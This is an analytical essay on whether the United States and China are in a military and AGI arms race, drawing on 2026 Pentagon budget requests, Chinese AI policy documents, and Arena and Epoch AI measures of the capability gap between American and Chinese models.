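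Most of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office set up in 2025. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

However, $46.0 billion of the AI money and $39.2 billion of the autonomy money depend on a separate $350 billion bill that Congress has not passed. Both sums are also meant to last several years, so counting them in a single year exaggerates the pace of spending. The table compares the request with and without them. The shares for 2026 and 2027 are the amounts divided by the department's totals for those years.

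| Budget year | What the money is for | Amount | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 (requested) | Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 (requested) | AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| 2027 (requested) | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | 3.7% |
| 2027 without those two sums | AI and command networks | $12.5 billion | 1.1% |
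| 2027 without those two sums | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $14.8 billion | 1.3% |

With the extra bill, spending on autonomy would quadruple in a year. Without it, that spending would grow by about 10% before inflation and keep the same share of the budget as in 2026.

The bill is unlikely to pass. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) described it as "likely off the table". Trump has urged the Senate to pass it immediately, but Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat, sees no way for it to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. Some of the planned drone purchases may go ahead without the bill. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reported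 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, suggested sacrificing some expensive traditional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. The Senate's spending committee also wants to spend more on drones, though through steady annual increases.

Wallace's threshold applies to whole military budgets, and by that measure the United States has already sped up. The Pentagon's total rose 17% before inflation, from $862 billion in 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 would add another 44%. The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* quotes a person familiar with the planning who says Democrats are likely to approve only about $1 trillion. That would end the surge after one year.

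The labels "AI" and "autonomy" also cover many things that are neither weapons nor very intelligent. The $46.0 billion would mainly buy government-owned data centres. The wider drone plan totals $53.6 billion, including defences against enemy drones. It sets aside $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems and $13.5 billion for a supply network to keep them running, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Only $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that would let autonomous machines work together at scale.

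### "Speed wins" and the Maven system

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems. He wrote that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by two American law professors (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), quotes the order as an example of the thinking it opposes. The order is good evidence that Hegseth believes there is a race, which gives some support to calling it an arms race under Gray's definition, but it can't show that China is racing too.

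The best-known American system already in use is Maven, which Palantir works on. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on a shared map, marks objects that might be targets, and helps officers decide which weapon to use against them. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network that passes target information between the military services.

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven in 2017. Its first job was to sift drone video from the war against the Islamic State, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Work had China very much in mind in those years, and Maven would be useful against it, but the Pentagon started the project for its own reasons, not in response to Chinese AI.

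### What China is doing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made AI part of their doctrine. Chinese planners describe a progression from mechanised warfare to "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks, and then to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, command forces and move supplies. Some Chinese military writers expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

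The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* presents the PLA as moving from doctrine to practice. In this year's exercises, Chinese units practised using crewed and uncrewed systems together and used AI to recognise targets and divide fire among them, according to a summary by SANA, Syria's state news agency. China also displayed a drone swarm called Atlas, underwater vehicles that steer themselves, and the Jiutian, a large drone that releases smaller ones. The commission has a hawkish record and recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Weapons shown at an exhibition or used in a planned exercise may also work far less well in a war.

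The PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment, according to a 2020 study of procurement records by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which CBS News cites in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. If the true figure was close to that minimum, it was less than 1% of Chinese military spending at the time, similar to the American share. In April 2026, CSET reviewed the PLA's purchasing documents again and concluded that the army was actively seeking advanced Nvidia chips. Such documents show what units want to buy, but they give little evidence of what units receive or whether it works, and they omit secret purchases.

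China does not publish a military AI budget as the Pentagon does, so nobody outside China can say whether the PLA's AI spending has grown by 10% a year or by 50%. The larger figures in circulation do not measure military spending. For example, Stanford researchers estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

China's overall military build-up is easier to see. In its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon called the build-up "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, against $152 billion for the United States, and that it had been ahead since 2022. Other researchers object to how the consultancy converts Chinese costs into American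 prices. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, thinks the result exaggerates the threat, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026).

Even if the estimate is right, it covers ships, aircraft and missiles as well as AI. The United States still spent far more on its military than China in 2025, $954 billion against $336 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of the three years to 2025, which is fast but below Wallace's threshold. AI may be contributing to a conventional arms race in the western Pacific, but that is different from an arms race in AI.

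### Are the two sides responding to each other?

The clearest signs that the two militaries have responded to each other predate the current AI boom. In 2014 the Pentagon began its "Third Offset", an effort to use autonomy and other new technologies to stay ahead of China and Russia, led largely by Work. Chinese officers studied it closely. In her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania found that American military initiatives had shaped much of the PLA's early thinking about AI. So in at least one case, American concern about Chinese forces led to a program that then worried Chinese planners.

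A second example came in 2023, when the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with its very large 2027 request, is Replicator's successor. But Replicator had stalled by 2025, according to an unsigned report at Puresource News. A government whose fear of a rival outweighed the cost would be unlikely to let such a programme stall.

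In both cases the Americans were responding to China's conventional strength. That is enough for an arms race in Gray's sense, which requires only that each side shape its forces around the other's. It does not support Sankar's view, in the answer about DeepSeek, that a Chinese advance in AI calls for an American one. There is little public evidence that either side has started or enlarged a military AI programme because of a particular programme on the other side.

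Officials explaining the 2027 drone request mostly talked about the war in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine's ability to pit drones against drones cheaply and in large numbers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Pentagon's written justification for the request cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and does not mention China. The acting comptroller told reporters that officials had drawn up the budget before the war with Iran began, so that war cannot have inspired the request, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*.

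Chinese researchers are watching Ukraine too. According to SANA's summary of the commission's findings, they complain that they lack realistic, varied data to train unmanned systems to recognise what their sensors detect, and the performance of Russian drones in Ukraine could help fill the gap. In Richardson's terms, the war raises g for both countries. Each would buy more drones after watching it even if the other did not exist, and to an outside observer the result would look much like a race.

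China still matters in the American debate, sometimes as a reason for policy and sometimes as a way to sell it. The same 2027 budget lists deterring China as one of four main aims. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the threats behind its recommendations, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. In December, Trump wrote that China spends over $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies, and that Congress must therefore approve his budget. His figure is about twelve times the Stockholm institute's estimate.

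The most direct American reaction to China's military AI has been to obstruct it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Two days later, the commission reported that the PLA was trying to get around American restrictions on chips. The new rules are one state's response to another, but they are trade policy, whereas Huntington and Gray were writing about the growth of weapons.

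### The sceptics' case, five years later

Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics and technology, argued in 2019 that the arms-race label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". In 2018, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed armies without being weapons themselves. Scharre drew on both in 2021. He conceded that the United States and China are competing and have roughly comparable capabilities, as Wallace's definition requires, but he thought military AI spending, at 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, was far too low to qualify as an arms race. Including private companies' much larger spending would not change this, because most of that money does not go into weapons.

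*AI and Arms Races*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, similarly says that the leading AI companies are chasing revenue and market share. It also warns that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story.

Scharre's argument about spending is weaker now, but how much weaker depends on Congress. If the whole 2027 request passed, AI and command networks would receive nearly twelve times the $5 billion of 2020, or about 42% growth a year. Without the extra bill, the rate would be about 14%, before adjusting for inflation. Even this lower rate is above the usual range for military budgets. But the 2020 and 2027 figures do not count quite the same things, and Wallace meant his thresholds for total spending. Spending on almost any new technology also grows fast when it starts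 from close to nothing. The Pentagon's spending on computers must once have done so, and few people would call that an arms race.

The point about general-purpose technology has held up better. Data centres are useful for payroll and medical records as well as targeting, and the Pentagon plans to use its AI for all three. The argument is weaker for attack drones that find their own targets, because these are clearly weapons and analysts can count them as they once counted battleships. If an arms race in AI develops, it will probably show up first in the number of autonomous weapons on each side.

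Scharre thought a looser kind of race was possible. Biologists speak of an arms race when predators and prey both evolve to be faster without either gaining an advantage. Armies could likewise use automation to speed up without pulling ahead of each other. In 2016, Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people can, "even if they're bad". A country that feared this might hand over more decisions to machines to keep up, without greatly increasing its budget, so the race would not show up in spending figures.

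On present evidence, "military competition" describes the situation better than "arms race". The United States has proposed an AI build-up fast enough for an arms race, but has not funded most of it. China's spending on military AI is unknown, and each country has reacted more clearly to the other's overall strength than to its AI. The term "arms race" could quickly become hard to reject if Congress funds the build-up and Chinese purchases of autonomous weapons then jump.

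### Does the best model give the best army?

The country with the best AI models won't necessarily have the best armed forces, though those who warn of an AI arms race usually assume it will. An army can use a model only after checking that it is secure, connecting it to military data, and training people to work with it. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that these steps can matter more than the model itself. According to his *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, approving a model for secret American networks takes more than 12 months in some cases.

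Graylin's most striking example is the war with Iran. He writes that American forces reportedly planned their operations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then 20 months old, because the approval process could not keep up with newer versions. He cites only "recent reports" and names no official or document, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the country with the best AI in the world planned its operations with a model released seven months before DeepSeek-R1. A Chinese army using R1 would have had newer technology, regardless of the gap between the two countries' best laboratories.

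The Pentagon is trying to shorten the delay. Its GenAI.mil service is supposed to give the whole department the latest commercial models, and the 2027 budget request includes money for testing AI tools in real time. Graylin believes that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, partly because the government already reviews models before their public release. He may be right, but a political review of a chatbot doesn't test whether it can do military tasks, such as distinguishing tanks from lorries. The PLA also has problems with data and chips.

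Skipping the tests is a poor solution. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet deadlines, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. The same kind of airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Speeding up one stage also does not guarantee that the whole program will finish sooner. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet it took 25 years to go from first concept to operational use.

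AI makes military systems harder to test because a system that has learned from data can fail in ways its makers did not foresee. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, which often does research for the Pentagon, judged that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform safely. An army that rushes new models into service could end up with weapons that its own officers don't trust and may not use.

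The Senate committee concluded that American operations in 2026 had exposed low stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity and slow buying of new technology. Even well-tested software that chooses targets faster is of little use to a commander who has run out of missiles. China's manufacturing strength could therefore matter more in a long war than a lead of a few months in AI.

Hacking is the main exception, because a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software can be useful almost as soon as it exists, without new factories or years of integration. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in April 2026 for this reason. Graylin replies that any lead based on software alone will be brief, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed as well as Mythos in cybersecurity tests and was available to the public.

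## Are the United States and China pursuing the same goal?

A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win it. Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this test to AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025; published by Springer as a book chapter in 2026). He found American companies competing hard to build AGI first, but no comparable effort by the Chinese state. If he is right, much of American AI policy aims to win a race against China that the Chinese state has not entered.

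### The case that China is not racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. They did want AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major spending on a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, while the leading AI companies, most of them American, were investing hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI.

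*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying it is plausible that AI will one day let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely. But he claims that China is not currently trying to reach that point first. Evidence about Chinese plans, money and chips could prove him wrong, but not arguments about how much a winner would gain.

### What the Chinese plans contain

China's main national policy on AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as AI+. Its numerical targets are for adoption. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but it does not explain how to calculate this rate. It also wants AI used in crop breeding, teaching, elder care, public tenders and the carbon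 market. According to Transformer, the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (Trivium China, 2026) describes it as the first important national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is half of a sentence in which the planners encourage work on AI agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in Euclera's English translation. They add that valuable applications should drive the development of models. A separate list of goals for brain science includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", alongside treatments for brain diseases.

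Even that half sentence may not be about AGI in the American sense. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), notes that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine with a human-like mind. She adds that the government's annual work report, issued the same month, did not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth exploring over several years but not urgent. But a participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* argued that five-year plans affect which provincial leaders win promotion. Even a vague line could therefore attract public money.

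We can't tell from the translation whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal, because Chinese scientists use the same term for something much closer to the American idea. The term appears in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans.

The rest of the Five-Year Plan contains plenty of competitive language, such as "fierce international competition". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He sees striking similarities between the plan and Trump's AI Action Plan, including the wish to speed up almost everything.

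MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a Chinese government plan's pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other fields. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The plan's wording helps explain the difference. In Euclera's translation, the plan applies "unconventional measures" to a list of technologies in which China wants decisive breakthroughs. The list includes chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software, but not AI models. The planners' most forceful language is about ending dependence on foreign suppliers, which would matter to China even if nobody expected AGI.

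Transformer reports that China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, also used the *People's Daily* to liken AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These technologies spread through whole economies. No country "won" electricity, and countries that adopted it late still benefited. But the comparison doesn't rule out rivalry. British steamships helped defeat China in the Opium Wars, so a Chinese official could easily conclude from the history of steam that falling behind is dangerous.

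### Why the location of China's chips matters

Most leading American companies expect to reach AGI by scaling, which means training larger models with more compute. Training such a model uses many thousands of closely connected chips at once. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and it spreads them among competing companies and many local data centres. If the Chinese government wanted to win a race to AGI by scaling, it would have a strong reason to move chips from other users to one or two laboratories. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted effort to do this, and any serious state-led attempt to reach AGI by scaling would require it.

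How a country uses its computing power is better evidence of its goals than official statements are. Leaders can praise AI adoption while planning something else, or announce ambitions that nobody funds, but taking computing power away from companies and their customers would be expensive, unpopular and hard to hide.

The Five-Year Plan includes a national computing network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that its purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had built data centres without checking whether anyone needed them, and many state-owned companies still run their own small ones. A network that finds spare machines for thousands of customers is not much use for training one enormous model. The planners' intention to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters is a better sign of interest in frontier models, although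 a government racing to develop them would probably be building such clusters already.

Beijing has even made it harder for Chinese companies to buy American chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it, according to Graylin. He cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any there. Officials who expected AGI within two or three years would probably have welcomed the chips. Restricting purchases makes more sense for officials who want to build up a domestic chip industry and think they have time to do it.

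However, China could race to build AGI without centralising compute. The US government has not taken control of private companies' chips either, yet American companies are trying to build AGI with their own money. Chinese companies could do the same on a smaller scale. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that scaling is the right route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads BIGAI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. A state programme based on their ideas might spend more on robots than on one giant data centre.

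### Evidence that China also wants AGI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. It argues that Beijing is pursuing adoption and AGI together because each helps the other. Adoption brings in revenue and public support, while research gives China advanced models that it controls.

Its best evidence comes from below the national level. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the creation of BIGAI in 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures to share compute across several cloud providers, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths" to AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024.

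These programmes show that parts of the Chinese state are paying for AGI research. They don't establish the Jamestown Foundation's claim that AGI is a top national priority. National planners could have made it one in March 2026, but they gave it only half a sentence. The foundation counts the AI+ targets as evidence, though those targets are for how widely people use AI agents, not for AGI research. The contests it cites in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for applications of general AI, which suggests that local officials often had useful software in mind.

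Both camps can quote Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. Xi said that China's AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua (2025). The Jamestown Foundation stresses another line, in which he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Xi evidently wants China to be ahead in AI, but neither line shows that he thinks AGI will decide who wins.

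Some Chinese executives are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's statement is an obvious exception.

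At least some Chinese companies have the same stated goal as OpenAI or Anthropic, though they have far less money and compute to pursue it. This weakens the claim that only Americans are racing, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state is racing, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with each other and often have commercial motives. According to Graylin, Alibaba released its models openly to attract customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers.

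The Chinese government does support the country's AI companies. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and reported energy subsidies that halve electricity costs for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reports that some large Chinese banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. This support could help a company that wants to build AGI, but it mostly rewards the use of Chinese technology. Sun thinks the government makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities but doesn't tell them which models to build.

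Comparisons between the two countries often set American companies against the Chinese government, which exaggerates the difference. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as determined to spread AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. The contrast with OpenAI is fair, but the contrast with the White House is weaker, because the White House also wants more AI in government and industry and more customers abroad. Both governments want national strength and technological leadership. In both countries, the clearest statements about building AGI come from companies.

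### Did Beijing's language change in 2026?

Chinese officials gave AI a larger diplomatic role in 2026. In July, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) interprets his attendance as a push to make AI a pillar of geopolitical strategy. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was competing for influence and users abroad, and open-weight models are well suited to that.

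In October the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that seem to give mixed evidence about whether China is racing. The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that they promised breakthroughs in AI theory and the use of China's "new nationwide system", which directs the resources of the whole state towards chosen technologies. They also warned officials against rushing into fashionable industries and said those responsible for major losses from blind investment would be held accountable. Threatening officials for overspending would be odd during an all-out sprint, although cutting local waste could also free money for a later one.

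Chinese authorities also began to talk more openly about AI's dangers. In September, The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reported a warning by Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting advances speed it up further. It said AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

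The *Qiushi* article is the year's most important event for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. If senior officials now believe an intelligence explosion is possible, they accept one of the ideas behind the American race to AGI. They could respond by trying to reach one first or by seeking an agreement to prevent one. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's view. In December Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said in remarks carried by the South China Morning Post that "development" came first and that fear was no reason to restrict it. He did support limits on systems that might change their own goals.

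American official language can mislead in the other direction. In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States led the world in "superintelligence". VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that this is his administration's preferred name for AI in general. The word alone doesn't show that Washington expects machines far more capable than people, or has a programme to build them.

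### Could China start late or in secret?

A secret Chinese programme is possible, especially if it relied more on new ideas than on huge numbers of chips. Graylin writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. A breakthrough at a Chinese state laboratory could likewise surprise Washington.

A programme based on scaling would be harder to hide, because satellites can see the very large data centres and power supplies it would need. If the state took chips from existing companies, their customers might face higher prices or delays, and new models might appear less often. Beijing might also approve, or even arrange, large purchases of Nvidia chips that it had discouraged. Well-known researchers might stop publishing, and companies that had always released their best models openly might suddenly keep them private.

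None of these signs would be convincing alone. Alibaba could stop releasing its models openly to make more money. Reported limits on foreign travel by Chinese AI staff could be part of a secret programme, but the government could also fear losing engineers or trade secrets to foreign companies. Several changes at once would be more convincing, particularly if they favoured the same laboratory.

China may be more likely to start racing later than to have started in secret. Chinese companies operate with considerable freedom, but Graylin notes that the state can still direct them when it thinks vital national interests are at stake. It has already pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. By his account, China also adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, which would help it expand its data centres suddenly. Ó hÉigeartaigh's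 view of China could therefore be right in 2025 but no longer hold in 2028. That possibility is a good reason to watch for a change, but not evidence that one has happened. American racing might itself persuade Beijing to join in.

### Several contests at once

Even if China is not racing to AGI, the two countries compete over AI in other ways. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND counted five races in *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, July 2025), which they summarise in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They thought the United States was narrowly ahead in the race to AGI but in a much weaker position in the others, so it could win that race and still lose the larger competition.

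The table lists the five races and assesses whether a single country could win each one.

| Race | What success would mean | Could one country win? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Building AGI first | Possibly, if being first brings a lasting lead |
| National security | Using AI better in armed forces and intelligence agencies | One could lead, but the other could still catch up or deter an attack |
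| The economy | Raising productivity while helping workers who lose their jobs | Both could succeed |
| Global technology | Supplying most of the world's chips, data centres and models | One could have the largest share, but probably not all of it |
| The "race to the bottom" | Nothing, since each side cuts corners on safety to keep up | No, both could lose |

China's position is strongest in the economic race. Kahl and Mitre point out that it leads the world in installing industrial robots and already has "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers. Its leaders also see automation as a way to cope with an ageing population. But both economies can gain from AI at the same time, because a more productive Chinese factory does not make an American hospital less efficient. Countries do still compete for export markets, and a richer China could afford a stronger army.

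The contest to supply the world with technology is closer to winner-takes-all, because a customer who chooses one country's supplier may not need the other's. David Sacks, the former White House official, said it would count as winning if 80% of the world used American technology. That would still leave one-fifth of the world to others. Kahl and Mitre worry that American companies concentrate on wealthy countries while China offers cheaper, "good enough" systems to poorer ones.

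Kahl and Mitre accept competition with China. They want strict export controls, better security at American laboratories, tax credits for AI in manufacturing, and limited cooperation with China on safety. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Kahl argues that there is no single finish line or victor and that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

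Graylin sorts AI competition into four types by their rules rather than by what is being competed over. In a simple race, the first to reach a fixed point wins. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny technology to the other. An innovation race has many rounds and can have many winners. In a platform race, which never ends, competitors try to get as many people as possible to build on their technology. Graylin thinks the United States is putting most of its effort into a simple race and an arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. He concludes that competitors "headed to different destinations" are not racing.

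Only a simple race must have a single winner, and Graylin doubts that AI has a fixed finish line. Companies often overtake each other on tests without gaining much. AGI would be a more important milestone, but people define it differently and might not agree on when someone had reached it.

Graylin explains the danger of pursuing different goals with the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and it would feed both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone, but it provides food for only a week. Each hunter does best by choosing the same animal as the other, since one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin sees the United States as hunting the stag (superintelligence) while China hunts hares (practical AI).

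The comparison assumes that no country can get the main prize alone. That may be true of *safe* superintelligence, if safety requires both countries to agree on limits. But many who believe in the race think one country could build superintelligence alone and keep most of the benefits. If they are right, the United States could achieve its goal without China's cooperation, and China is making a serious mistake by settling for smaller gains.

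## How large is the American lead, and how quickly do rivals catch up?

On most measures, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap was weeks on a few measures and most of a year on others. A leader whose rivals catch up half a year later can take everything only if something decisive happens in those six months.

### Stanford's 2.7%

The most quoted figure comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In April, Stanford HAI (2026) announced that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March.

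The number comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, according to Stanford HAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, was 39 points behind.

In a chess-style system, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. If d is the leader's advantage in points, then, leaving out ties:

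leader's share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 39 points means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, which implies a preference rate of about 85%. Chinese models have therefore closed much of the gap, as judged by Arena's voters. But expressing the current gap as 2.7% means very little, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would become 1.6%.

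The gap hasn't shrunk steadily either. Gilad Abiri, arguing against deregulation, cited a fall from 9% to 2%. Those figures came from Arena ratings in the previous year's index, so the gap grew slightly between early 2025 and March 2026. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% and called that the lowest on record, but Stanford's March figure was lower.

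Arena also measures what people like rather than what a model can do. Most voters can judge a poem or a web page, but few can tell whether a long proof is right.

### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and the number s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

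expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's researchers look for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, so they can rate a model even if it has no scores on some of the tests.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model on the index was on average seven months behind the best model in the world, measured by how long ago the world's best model had reached the same level. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American. But Stanford HAI, using Arena, wrote that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

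A gap in months can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the ECI and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were still about eight points behind the best closed ones. But the lag averaged only four months, because the leaders were now gaining eight points in less time. The blogger thezvi made the same observation in *On Kimi K3*, writing that fewer months separated the two groups but that each month now brought more progress.

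The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI uses a statistical method similar to Epoch AI's and adds private tests whose questions no developer has seen. In a May evaluation, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, though DeepSeek had presented its model as roughly equal to recent American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

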